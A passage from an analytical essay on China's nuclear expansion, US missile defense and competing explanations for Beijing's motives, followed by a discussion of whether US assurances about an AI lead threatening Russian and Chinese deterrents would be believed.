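|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles, one warhead each | 2 | 0.125 | 12% |
| 20 missiles, five warheads each | 10 | 0.6 | 48% |
| 100 missiles, one warhead each | 10 | 0.6 | 48% |
| 320 missiles, one warhead each | 32 | 21.7 | 100% |

The second and third rows give the same result, but the force in the third row is much harder to attack. If the United States aimed two nuclear warheads at each silo, it would need 40 for the 20 missiles and 200 for the 100. Attacking all 320 new silos and 48 DF-5 silos would take 736 warheads, almost half of the 1,550 that New START allowed, and the United States also has to deter Russia. It would have to aim warheads at empty silos too if it couldn't tell which ones were empty.

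Mobile missiles survive by being hard to find. Kristensen and colleagues think no enemy could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because their launchers are in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. If so, China's ability to retaliate was fairly secure before it built the new silos, though Chinese military planners might not want to rely on American analysts' judgment about this.

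The submarines have added less so far. A submarine that escaped attack and fired 12 single-warhead missiles would get at least one past GMD, which can engage only 11. But the submarines are noisy by American and Russian standards, and in a war China would probably keep them in protected waters near its coast. Their newest missile, the JL-3, cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the fleet is mainly based. From farther north, it can reach only the northwestern states.

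In July 2021 China also tested a glider that flew around the world, traveling about 40,000 kilometers in more than 100 minutes, and came down close to its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States from an unexpected direction and release its glider with little warning. Of all China's new weapons, it most resembles the ones Putin announced in 2018, and missile defense is the most obvious reason to want it.

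### Early warning and faster launch

China's new silos cannot move, so they would be vulnerable to accurate nuclear warheads if China waited for an attack to land before launching. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch missiles as soon as it detects an attack, a posture that Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike."

According to the Pentagon, which Korda quotes, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then probably confirm the attack. An American ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders would have some 25 minutes to decide and act, though a missile from a nearby submarine would leave them much less. Warning was of little use to China in 2002, when its missiles took about two hours to fuel, but solid-fuel missiles can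 launch almost at once.

If China had 100 loaded silos and waited for an attack to land, ten missiles would survive and on average 0.6 warheads would get through US defenses. If it launched all 100 before the attack landed, about 90 would get through. Filling all 320 silos and then waiting would get only about 22 through, so a reliable warning system would do more for Chinese retaliation than 220 extra missiles. It would also let China fire its missiles together instead of in the uneven sequence that some American experts hope US defenses could handle.

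China does not yet seem able to do this on an ordinary day. It stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, and Kristensen (2026) estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January. According to American intelligence reports, corruption had also left some silos with lids that did not open properly. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would hit it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the account whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

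Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a more aggressive policy, since China might want to be able to disperse and launch its forces quickly in a crisis. In *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) thinks China probably is adopting early warning counterstrike while keeping its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The two are compatible if the warning is correct, but if China launched on a false warning, it would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

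### Why the growth came so late

China's warhead build-up accelerated after US interceptor deployment had slowed or stopped. From about 2006 to 2019, while the United States was deploying most of its 44 interceptors, China added roughly seven warheads a year. From 2019 to 2026, China added about 47 warheads a year, while the United States added few interceptors or none.

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, uses this timing to argue that American weapons were not the main cause of the build-up. He points out that the United States improved its forces gradually and fairly openly, and that China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 or after Bush left the ABM Treaty. Even if the programs of the 2020s began as a response to Bush, that would not explain why China had to build three huge silo fields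 at once.

Part of the answer may be that new missiles take a long time to develop. China began work on the DF-41 in the late 1990s and put it into service more than twenty years later. Warhead counts also leave out much of what China did in the slow years, when it was replacing easily found missiles with mobile ones. That was a reasonable response to an American defense that was still small. But the DF-41's development started before the United States left the treaty, so the missile is weak evidence that Bush's withdrawal caused the build-up.

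Zhang argues, more convincingly, that China sizes its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders consider the main adversary. In the 1980s this was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped enlarging its force and producing material for warheads. It could barely retaliate against the United States, but the two countries were then close to being allies. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main adversary, and it set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. This would explain why China tolerated a weak deterrent for so long, as Wu found, and why it later stopped doing so.

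If Zhang's dates are right, several American actions came too late to cause the original decision. Congress removed the word "limited" in December 2016. In 2019 Trump promised to shield every American city, and in 2020 the SM-3 destroyed its intercontinental-range target. These events may have persuaded Beijing to build faster, which would fit Zhao's account of an early decision to expand and an acceleration as relations worsened. A study by CEPA, a research organization, calls American decisions the key driver of China's nuclear posture and gives Trump's planned shield as the example, but that plan can help explain only what China does next.

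### How large a force the shield could justify

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how many of China's new missiles could be a response to missile defense. Suppose China's leaders wanted an average of two single-warhead missiles to get through after a first strike, as many as its 20 missiles would have delivered without a shield. The table shows how many missiles they would need before the attack. The last column adds the 20 interceptors the United States has planned.

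| Share of missiles a first strike destroys | No shield | 44 interceptors | 64 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 123 | 170 |
| 95% | 40 | 246 | 340 |
| 97.5% | 80 | 493 | 680 |

The 44 interceptors multiply the number of missiles China needs by about six in every row. Missile defense could therefore justify a large Chinese build-up even though the system is small and China's leaders want no more retaliation than before. But the number needed also depends on how many missiles an American first strike would destroy. Against 44 interceptors, 475 launchers would be excessive if a Chinese planner expected to lose 90% of the missiles, but slightly too few if the planner expected to lose 97.5%.

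Nobody outside China knows which row of the table Chinese planners use. Planners who expected the United States to build many more interceptors would have wanted an even larger force. The size of China's arsenal is consistent with a fear of missile defense, but it is a poor test of that explanation because a sufficiently worried planner can justify an arsenal of almost any size.

### Fear of a disarming strike

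Most analysts who emphasize fear do not treat missile defense as a separate cause. Zhang thinks China's leaders worried above all about whether their forces would survive American counterforce weapons and defenses. *Raising the Minimum* (Goldstein, 2022) lists missile defense among the causes, along with American nuclear doctrine and the steep decline in relations. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) examines debates among Chinese strategists and finds that nuclear and conventional forces were becoming part of the same security dilemma. For example, the United States may want precise conventional missiles to defend Taiwan or Japan, but China has to consider whether they could also hit its nuclear launchers.

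The silos' location supports this explanation. Kristensen and colleagues note that the three fields lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other known ICBM bases, out of reach of American conventional cruise missiles. By the earlier estimate, disabling 300 silos would take 1,200 conventional weapons even with 3-meter accuracy. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has a particular reason to want missiles that can survive such an attack.

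In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) says that American scholars' arguments about nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm a rival, reinforced Beijing's concerns, as did official American interest in damage limitation. Lieber and Press wrote in 2006 that the United States was close to nuclear primacy. American officials could truthfully say that an academic article was not government policy, but Chinese readers could still check its assumptions against American weapons.

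In his 2024 report, Zhao argues that silos are not the most cost-effective way to beat missile defenses, and that China could have chosen maneuvering missiles, better decoys or unusual flight paths, as Russia did. But he accepts that large numbers of silos may be particularly useful for preventing a disarming first strike. His argument weakens the case for missile defense as the sole cause of the build-up, but gives some support to the explanation that China feared a first strike and missile defense in combination.

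### Great-power status and Xi Jinping

Zhao thinks political beliefs mattered more than either. In his account, Xi expected tension with the United States to grow and wanted a larger nuclear force to change how Washington saw the balance of power. Xi believed that if Americans respected China's strength, they would accept a peaceful relationship with it and stop threatening its political system. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarizes a later version of Zhao's argument, in which Beijing believed its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

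He also points out that shortly before the silos were discovered, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. In private, many still do not understand the military reason for the build-up. He adds that if American weapons were the main reason, the Chinese government could have said so and put pressure on Washington. Officials instead denied any significant expansion and said China was modernizing its arsenal for "reliability and safety."

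The experts' surprise shows that the decision came from the top, but not why Xi made it. A leader can fear for his deterrent more than his experts do, especially if he listens mostly to generals. China's silence about its reasons for the build-up is better evidence of his motives, because Xi had been willing to criticize American missile defenses in public since taking office in 2012. But Beijing could not have blamed them for the build-up without admitting to it, which would have undercut its claim to keep only a minimum force. China also relies on secrecy to help protect its missiles.

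Status alone does not explain the timing either. Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status in 2016, but Zhao quotes every Chinese leader since Mao linking nuclear weapons to national standing. Deng Xiaoping did so in 1988 while keeping the arsenal small. Xi departed from his predecessors by removing their restraints on the military, sidelining the traditional experts, and coming to see the United States as a threat to Communist Party rule. Seeing the United States this way is a kind of fear, so Zhao's explanation overlaps with Zhang's more than their emphasis suggests. Zhao and Zhang differ over whether Xi wanted missiles that would survive an attack or a force large enough to impress Washington.

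A verifiable limit on interceptors might have led China to settle for a smaller force if Zhang is right, but if Zhao is right, it would have helped mainly as a sign that Washington accepted China as an equal.

### Taiwan and regional nuclear weapons

China may also want to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, or keep such a war conventional. An American president might threaten to use a few nuclear weapons to stop an invasion, but the threat would be less believable if China could respond with a few of its own. Cheng cites the analysts David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who think China wants both a secure ability to retaliate and the flexibility to deter limited nuclear use.

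The best evidence for this is the DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometers, which can hit Guam but not the continental United States. The Pentagon estimates that China had 18 launchers in 2018 and 300 in 2025. It also thinks China is probably seeking nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, and that the DF-26 would be well suited to delivering them. GMD cannot explain why China built these missiles, because they would not fly toward the territory GMD defends.

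Most DF-26s probably have conventional missions. Kristensen and colleagues assign only about 100 warheads to them, a sixth of the Chinese total, and some of these replaced warheads on an older regional missile. Taiwan could still help explain the much larger ICBM force. If China were sure it could retaliate against American cities, it would have less to fear from American nuclear threats during an invasion. The same silos can protect China from nuclear blackmail and make it safer for China to attack Taiwan, so we can't tell from the silos alone which purpose China had in mind.

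### What American officials think China wants

In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, called the build-up a "strategic breakout." Other American officials have said that China wants to match the United States. In *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, Ellis (2025) accepts that China's posture looked purely defensive for several decades, but lists developments since the late 2010s that have alarmed Washington, including the ability to deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air.

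Warhead numbers do not support the claim about parity. Even the Pentagon's projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, which it has not repeated since 2022, is less than half the current American stockpile. Cheng also concludes that parity is probably not China's goal. American forecasts of China's arsenal have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon counted a little over 200.

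The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from 620 in mid-2026, China would have to add about 95 a year. It added about 100 a year from 2020, but the Pentagon reported a slower pace in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and the Federation of American Scientists' estimate rose by only about 20 warheads between 2025 and 2026.

The milder American claim, that China wants more than a minimum deterrent, is harder to judge because China has never said how large that minimum is. Its November 2025 white paper again promised to keep its forces at "the minimum level required for national security." By the table above, the minimum for a cautious planner could be 20 missiles or 680, depending on American forces. Some analysts think China's main aim is to intimidate its adversaries, rather than to maintain a minimum deterrent or win a nuclear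 war. *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States* (Lee and Lee, 2025) argues that Beijing deliberately combines rapid growth with secrecy for this purpose. Secrecy could have that effect, but China was also secretive when it had 20 missiles, which gave it little ability to intimidate anyone.

### Which American weapons worried Beijing

China's public complaints about missile defense did little to resolve these doubts. Zhao found in his 2020 report that China rarely explained which American systems threatened which of its interests. Officials did not say whether they worried more about China's ability to retaliate against the United States, its nuclear missiles for use in Asia, or its conventional missiles. Some Chinese experts contradicted one another, and some of their technical claims were wrong. They also did not separate the military effects of a radar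 or interceptor from its political effects, such as closer ties between the United States and its allies.

Each of these concerns would call for a different American response. A cap on interceptors in Alaska would help if China feared for its ICBMs, but not if it feared for its conventional missiles aimed at American bases in Japan. If China's real objection was to the American alliance with South Korea, no technical limit would satisfy it. An American negotiator could not tell which concession would matter most, and might reasonably have feared that China would respond to one with a new complaint.

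Beijing's response was just as hard to interpret. Prominent Chinese experts proposed exploiting weaknesses throughout the American system with better missiles, cyberattacks, electronic jamming and strikes on satellites, with little discussion of how much would be enough. Americans could see this as an answer to missile defense or as an attempt to compete in every area. In May 2020 the state-run *Global Times* published an article by Hu Xijin, then its editor, calling for 1,000 warheads. Work on the first silos had started two months earlier, and nobody outside China could tell whether Hu was speaking for the government.

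The United States added to the confusion by never explaining how China should tell interceptors meant for North Korea from those that could stop Chinese missiles. Washington at least stated a purpose, though this settled little. China would not define the fear or admit to the build-up that it asked the United States to address.

### What would help settle the dispute

Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, wrote that scholars and policymakers outside China do not know why it is modernizing its nuclear forces so fast. Documents from the 2015 and 2016 reforms would help most, particularly any that gave the number of warheads China wanted to deliver and the American defenses it expected them to face. A large number set without reference to American weapons would support Zhao's view. Historians are unlikely to see such documents soon.

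The number of silos China fills may provide some evidence of its aims. If China mainly wants to absorb an attack, it could leave many of them permanently empty, since each would still draw American warheads. It would fill them if it wanted to match American numbers, probably with missiles carrying several warheads. For now, empty silos may just mean that China has not produced enough missiles, so observers will have to wait until construction is complete.

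The size at which China stops expanding its arsenal may be better evidence of its motives. It stopped in the 1980s, when it judged its force large enough against the Soviet Union. Its existing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium are probably enough for about 1,000 warheads, and going much further would require new production. China has been building two reactors at Xiapu, officially for civilian use, that could by some estimates yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. If China used that plutonium to pass 1,000 warheads while American defenses stayed small, fear of those defenses would be a much weaker explanation for the build-up. Outsiders could infer very little from the same decision if the United States had already started putting interceptors into orbit.

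## Would assurances about an AI lead be believed?

A large American lead in artificial intelligence could threaten Russia's and China's ability to retaliate even if the United States never put an interceptor into orbit. If better software helped the United States find more of their missiles before a war, fewer would survive an American first strike, and the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California might stop much of what was left. A president with such a lead would probably want to tell Moscow and Beijing that the technology was meant for other purposes and that their nuclear forces were safe.

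### What advocates of an American lead have offered

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed one version of this assurance in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the United States and its allies must be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Once it was clear they would win, they should offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs" in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

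Earlier in the same essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that the lead would probably be decisive enough "even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent." The government offering the guarantee could therefore break it at little risk. He rejected treaties to restrain AI because "breakout" would be too easy. That objection is at least as strong against his own proposal, since a promise of noninterference would do even less to stop a government that changed its mind.

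Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants a group of democracies to hold the lead. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, his 2024 essay on the subject envisions AI that might secure "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies." The physicist Max Tegmark reports that Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente." In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei wrote that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself against autocracies and "contain them."

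Amodei was not sure that nuclear deterrence would hold against such AI, which might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He was worried about autocracies using AI this way, but officials in Moscow or Beijing can read the passage with the roles reversed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. Anthropic has written that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted soon.

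A rival could cite American policy statements both for and against believing such assurances. In January 2025 President Trump made it official policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance." But the National Security Strategy of November 2025, which the National Institute for Public Policy excerpts, criticized earlier leaders for seeking "permanent American domination of the entire world." It said that other countries' affairs concern the United States only if they directly threaten American interests. Washington would decide what counted as a threat, as it did in 2015 when the question was whether Iran still posed one.

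In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covered how a country launches its own weapons, so either country could honor it while using AI to find the other's. None of these texts contains a specific promise not to use AI against a rival's retaliatory forces, so the assurance considered here has to be hypothetical. Suppose a future president says that the United States will not use AI to find, disable or intercept Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons.

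### How AI might weaken retaliation

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how AI might help a state prevent nuclear retaliation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. A state could destroy a rival's weapons before launch, stop the launch order from getting through, or intercept the missiles in flight. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could help with all three but would probably not make a disarming strike safe to attempt, at least while the technology improves gradually.

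AI seems best suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China's military parades in Beijing provide pictures for training software to recognize the launchers. Even if the software only narrowed down the area where a launcher might be, an attacker would need fewer nuclear warheads to cover it.

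Submarines are harder to find. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites, but it would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Countries can also broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys, and can protect mobile launchers by hanging netting over roads or building fake trucks. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that much of this is low-tech, so a country could protect its forces without matching the leader's AI.

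The Cold War offers some support for both sides of this argument. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But Winter-Levy says this advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to do more by making military hardware cheap. His paper *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes large fleets of satellites that would spot submarine wakes by radar and use lasers to detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface. The lasers need clear weather, and only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously. Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller nuclear warheads, reducing the deaths from a disarming strike from millions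 to tens of thousands. Chinese military writers had a similar worry, that a president would find conventional weapons easier to use than nuclear ones.

Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making such hardware by a factor of ten. He bases this partly on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, where research takes 28 to 48% of spending and overhead another 21 or 22%. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by half to two-thirds, so a tenfold cut would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale argues that much of the price of parts also pays for engineering and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

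His missile defense example is too favorable to the defender because it assumes a hundredfold fall in cost rather than the tenfold fall he forecasts. In it, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and a defender who fired four at each warhead would still spend four times as much as the attacker. AI could also help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, though rivals could stage misleading missile tests to spoil the data used to train it.

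Stopping the launch order is the most uncertain way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, and Russia built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand," to retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not on a network, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. Pimpale considers outright hacking of warning systems unlikely, but he thinks AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model does, could confuse or delay them, and a delay might be enough for an attacker.

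### The same 44 interceptors against fewer missiles

The earlier retaliation formula shows how much a better search could achieve without any improvement in missile defense. The table assumes, as before, that Russia starts with 1,500 warheads and that the United States fires four interceptors at each one launched.

| Share of Russian warheads destroyed | Warheads surviving | Average number arriving |
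|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 139.7 |
| 99% | 15 | 4.7 |
| 99.3% | 11 | 0.7 |
| 99.7% | 5 | 0.3 |

Reducing the number of surviving warheads from 150 to 15 cuts the number that arrive from about 140 to about five. To get the same result against 150 warheads with interceptors alone, the United States would need 750 interceptors, firing five at each warhead. At $70 million each, the additional 706 would cost about $49 billion, and Russia could watch the silos being built. If the reduction in surviving warheads came instead from software that searched existing satellite images, Russia might see nothing.

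Better sorting of decoys would help against a small force in the same way. In the earlier example of two surviving Chinese missiles with ten convincing decoys each, there was a 44% chance that at least one warhead got through. If AI could pick out the warheads perfectly, that chance would drop to 12% with the same 44 interceptors.

But a single mistake could undo all of this. One Russian submarine with about 100 warheads would get roughly 90 past the shield. Even if the United States somehow destroyed every submarine, it would have to deal with Russia's 198 mobile missiles. Suppose AI gave it a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them would be

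0.99^198 ≈ 14%

On average two missiles would survive. If each carried three warheads, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one warhead got past the interceptors. An American president ought to find that risk unacceptable, but a Russian general would notice that the United States had about a 65% chance of escaping retaliation altogether.

### The argument from missile defense to AI

The case for expecting an AI assurance to fail runs roughly as follows:

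1. Russia and China did not rely on American assurances about missile defense.
2. They had good reason not to, because the program had no ceiling and no president could bind the next one.
3. An AI lead would share both features.
4. It could threaten their retaliatory forces at least as much as missile defense did.
5. They would therefore not rely on an assurance about AI either, and would act to protect themselves.

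Putin said in 2001 that the American withdrawal was no threat, which could be raised as an objection to the opening claim. But he was relying on Russian missiles to get through American defenses, and Russia soon acted to make sure they still could. His later anger was partly political, so Russia's statements are poor evidence of what he believed. What Russia built still shows that it did not depend on Bush's word.

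It is harder to show that the lack of a ceiling on missile defenses caused the distrust. Zhao thinks Xi's view of the United States as a threat to Communist Party rule mattered more than any particular weapon, and China accepted a very weak deterrent in the 1980s, when relations were good. If he is right, the history of missile defense is a weaker guide to whether assurances about AI would be believed than the state of US-Chinese relations. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar reason for doubting that China would trust a United States with superintelligence: Washington has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as challenging its core interests. An assurance would then fail today however it was worded, but it might succeed between countries on better terms.

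The two technologies are fairly similar. The United States has an obvious reason to want software that finds North Korean mobile launchers, just as it had reason to want interceptors that could stop North Korean missiles. The same software could search for Chinese launchers. A president could truthfully say that the program was for North Korea, and a later president could use it against China with much less effort than it takes to build a silo. AI also has no equivalent of the 44 interceptors, whose number stayed low for two decades and gave rivals some evidence of American restraint.

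One important difference is that Russia and China can use AI themselves. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Lalwani cites, has argued that AI could improve military deception and so offset better surveillance. China might also expect to catch up. Delaney notes that if progress is slow enough, or if China can steal American models, the United States may never have a decisive lead. But China has less computing power, so it might not be able to compete even with the same models.

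Lalwani and Winter-Levy's doubts are the best reply to the claim that AI could threaten a country's ability to retaliate as much as missile defense did. For now, those doubts are persuasive about submarines but less so about mobile launchers and command networks, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge that very rapid progress could change their answer. But Chinese planners worried less about the American interceptors of 2002 than about what might follow them. Evidence that AI cannot yet find submarines might therefore reassure them as little as evidence that GMD had failed half its tests.

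China might not act even if it disbelieved the assurance. Delaney points out that the United States could be able to defeat China and still decide that a confrontation was not worthwhile, particularly if it had more to gain from trade and economic growth. Chinese leaders might judge American incentives the same way, but they would then be trusting American self-interest, which they could do without any assurance.

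### What a rival could see, and how soon

Russian satellites could count American silos. Winter-Levy thinks rivals would also see a large new network of undersea sensors or interceptors, but might not notice if the United States got much better at analyzing intelligence it already collected. This makes an honest assurance harder to believe, because a rival that looks for a secret program and finds nothing learns very little.

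As a made-up example, suppose China is 60% confident that the United States has no program to undermine China's deterrent. It then looks for such a program and finds no sign of one.

| What the program would consist of | Chance that China would notice it | Confidence after noticing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New silos and large radars | 95% | 97% |
| Software applied to existing data | 20% | 65% |

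The United States could reassure China to some extent by not building missile defenses, but a country that held back on AI software would look almost the same as one that was developing it in secret.

A secret capability is of limited use for making threats, however. The United States would have to reveal that it could find Chinese missiles before it could use that ability to coerce China, and China would then move the missiles more often and build decoys. Secrecy would be most valuable to a government that intended to attack. If China discovered that the United States had hidden such a program after promising not to have one, it would have more reason for alarm than it had over interceptors that Congress debated in public.

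Winter-Levy also compares how fast AI gives one side an advantage with how fast the other side can adapt. China could put netting over roads within weeks, but a new class of submarine takes many years. If AI moved faster than these remedies, one side might be exposed for a dangerous period. But American forces would need time to test the software, write new plans and train people to use it, and he expects these delays to last even if the technology improves almost overnight.

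The United States has tested GMD interceptors 20 times, but it cannot rehearse a disarming strike. An attacker also could not test its malware on a rival's command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president who acted on that report would be risking American cities if it were wrong.

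That should make a president more cautious, and it is probably the best reason for Moscow and Beijing to think their deterrents would survive an American lead. But they can't test their forces against a real attack either. They would have to judge how much confidence an American leader might place in AI, and some of them already worried that presidents believed exaggerated claims about missile defense. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how users of new military technology tend to swing between trusting it too little and trusting it too much, and warns that AI would have few real nuclear crises to learn from.

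### What one failed assurance can show

People study the missile defense assurances because they failed. A case chosen for that reason can show how an assurance goes wrong, but not how often that happens. A fair test would also include cases in which rivals believed a strong state's promise of restraint, both those in which they were right to believe it and those in which they were wrong.

The ABM Treaty is a useful comparison because it involved the same two rivals and the same kind of weapon. For thirty years both accepted a limit on missile defense that the other could check, and neither built a nationwide system. This suggests that rivals who will not accept a promise may accept a limit they can check, even when they are as hostile as the superpowers were in 1972.

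The treaty had easier conditions than an agreement on AI would have. Neither side gave up much, since the defenses of the time worked poorly, and both kept adding nuclear warheads for years. When the United States later wanted a defense against new threats, it withdrew. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence that a limit would survive once the technology became valuable. Aschenbrenner thinks Cold War agreements on offensive weapons were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and had little to fear from a sudden violation. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a violation would matter far more.

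The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 may be a closer parallel to a large AI lead. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in those four years, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to American leaders' moral and political objections to starting another war. This restraint was genuine, but the Soviet Union did not want to depend on it and built its own bomb. Its response looks much like China's later response to missile defense.

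Gorbachev did persuade his rivals of his good intentions by giving up things that an aggressor would have kept. These cases are too few to show how likely Russia or China would be to believe an American assurance about AI, but they suggest that it would depend heavily on whether Washington also gave something up. Giving something up could conflict with the reasons people give for wanting the lead. A coalition that hoped to use AI to "contain" autocracies would lose some of its leverage if it guaranteed that their nuclear deterrents would keep working.

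### Bigger arsenals or sabotage

Pimpale expects a country that did not believe the assurance to respond first by building more silos, submarines and mobile launchers and keeping its forces on higher alert. China has already done much of this, partly because of missile defense. Pimpale warns that this response would eventually stop working if the leader could use AI to counter each new missile for less than the missile cost.

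Preparing to launch faster would cost less than building missiles but could be more dangerous. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that countries might plan to launch on warning or let commanders in the field decide when to fire. Goldstein and Salib consider automatic "dead hand" systems that would launch unless someone regularly canceled the order. A weak state might even threaten to damage the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defense could stop. Such steps would discourage an attack on the arsenal but make accidental nuclear war more likely. Winter-Levy gives the smaller example of launchers having more accidents when they are driven faster to avoid detection.

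Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in 2025 that rivals would attack the AI project itself. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In their account, each great power knows that a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate it, so each will sabotage any project that seems close to succeeding. The attacks might start with hacking and go as far as strikes on data centers. They argued that the expectation of such attacks keeps every power from racing ahead.

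Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and puts a rough probability on each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

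These are one researcher's guesses. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, 39%. Delaney thinks the logic for sabotage is strong but that Chinese leaders might find it hard to act on. In Delaney's view, attacking American data centers would risk a major war, and there is no obvious moment to do it.

Governments might also fail to notice that a rival is pulling ahead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to how advanced a project is, because a new algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a powerful model that had cost much less than its American rivals. A government could overlook a similar breakthrough, or it could mistake another country's stockpiling of chips for ordinary cloud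 computing as a threat and attack. Delaney is more confident that China would notice, partly because he expects American companies to remain vulnerable to Chinese spies.

If rivals cannot tell how close the United States is, they are more likely to build up their weapons than to attempt sabotage. An attack on a data center has to be well timed because, as Pimpale notes, it will achieve little once the other side has trained its most capable models. A government can build missiles and decoys without knowing the state of American research, and they will be useful against other threats too. Russia and China responded to their uncertainty about missile defense with this kind of buildup. Their past behavior is a better guide here than a theory no country has yet put into practice, though they never believed that one American program could leave them permanently powerless.

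Either response would start early, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal. He wanted to offer noninterference once the United States was clearly going to win, partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage. By then China would have spent years preparing in case no offer came. The United States would also have less reason to accept limits, since it would no longer need China's cooperation. An assurance would be more likely to affect Chinese decisions if it came before the lead was decisive and included something China could check.

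### Limits that the other side could check

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power each side uses for military research. A rival could detect cheating on some of these caps much more easily than on others.

| What a treaty might cap | What the other side could observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in silos | The silos, by satellite | Ships can carry other interceptors |
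| Satellites | Their number and orbits | Civilian and military ones can look alike |
| Undersea sensors | Ships laying cables, and devices in its own waters | Small sensors and drones are easy to hide |
| Computing power | Data centers and their use of electricity | The work the chips are doing is invisible |
| AI models | Very little without access to them | A government can copy or retrain them in secret |

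Limits on physical equipment are the most promising place to start, for the same reason that the ABM Treaty restricted radars. Better software can extract more information from existing satellite data, but tracking submarines continuously would probably require many more sensors. Limiting the number of sensors would still give a rival time to react, even with no restrictions on software. A rule about where sensors can be placed might be easier to check than a limit on their number. If the United States agreed to keep undersea sensors out of the waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol near their own coast, China could check by searching those waters itself. The US Navy would probably object that it also needs to follow Chinese attack submarines.

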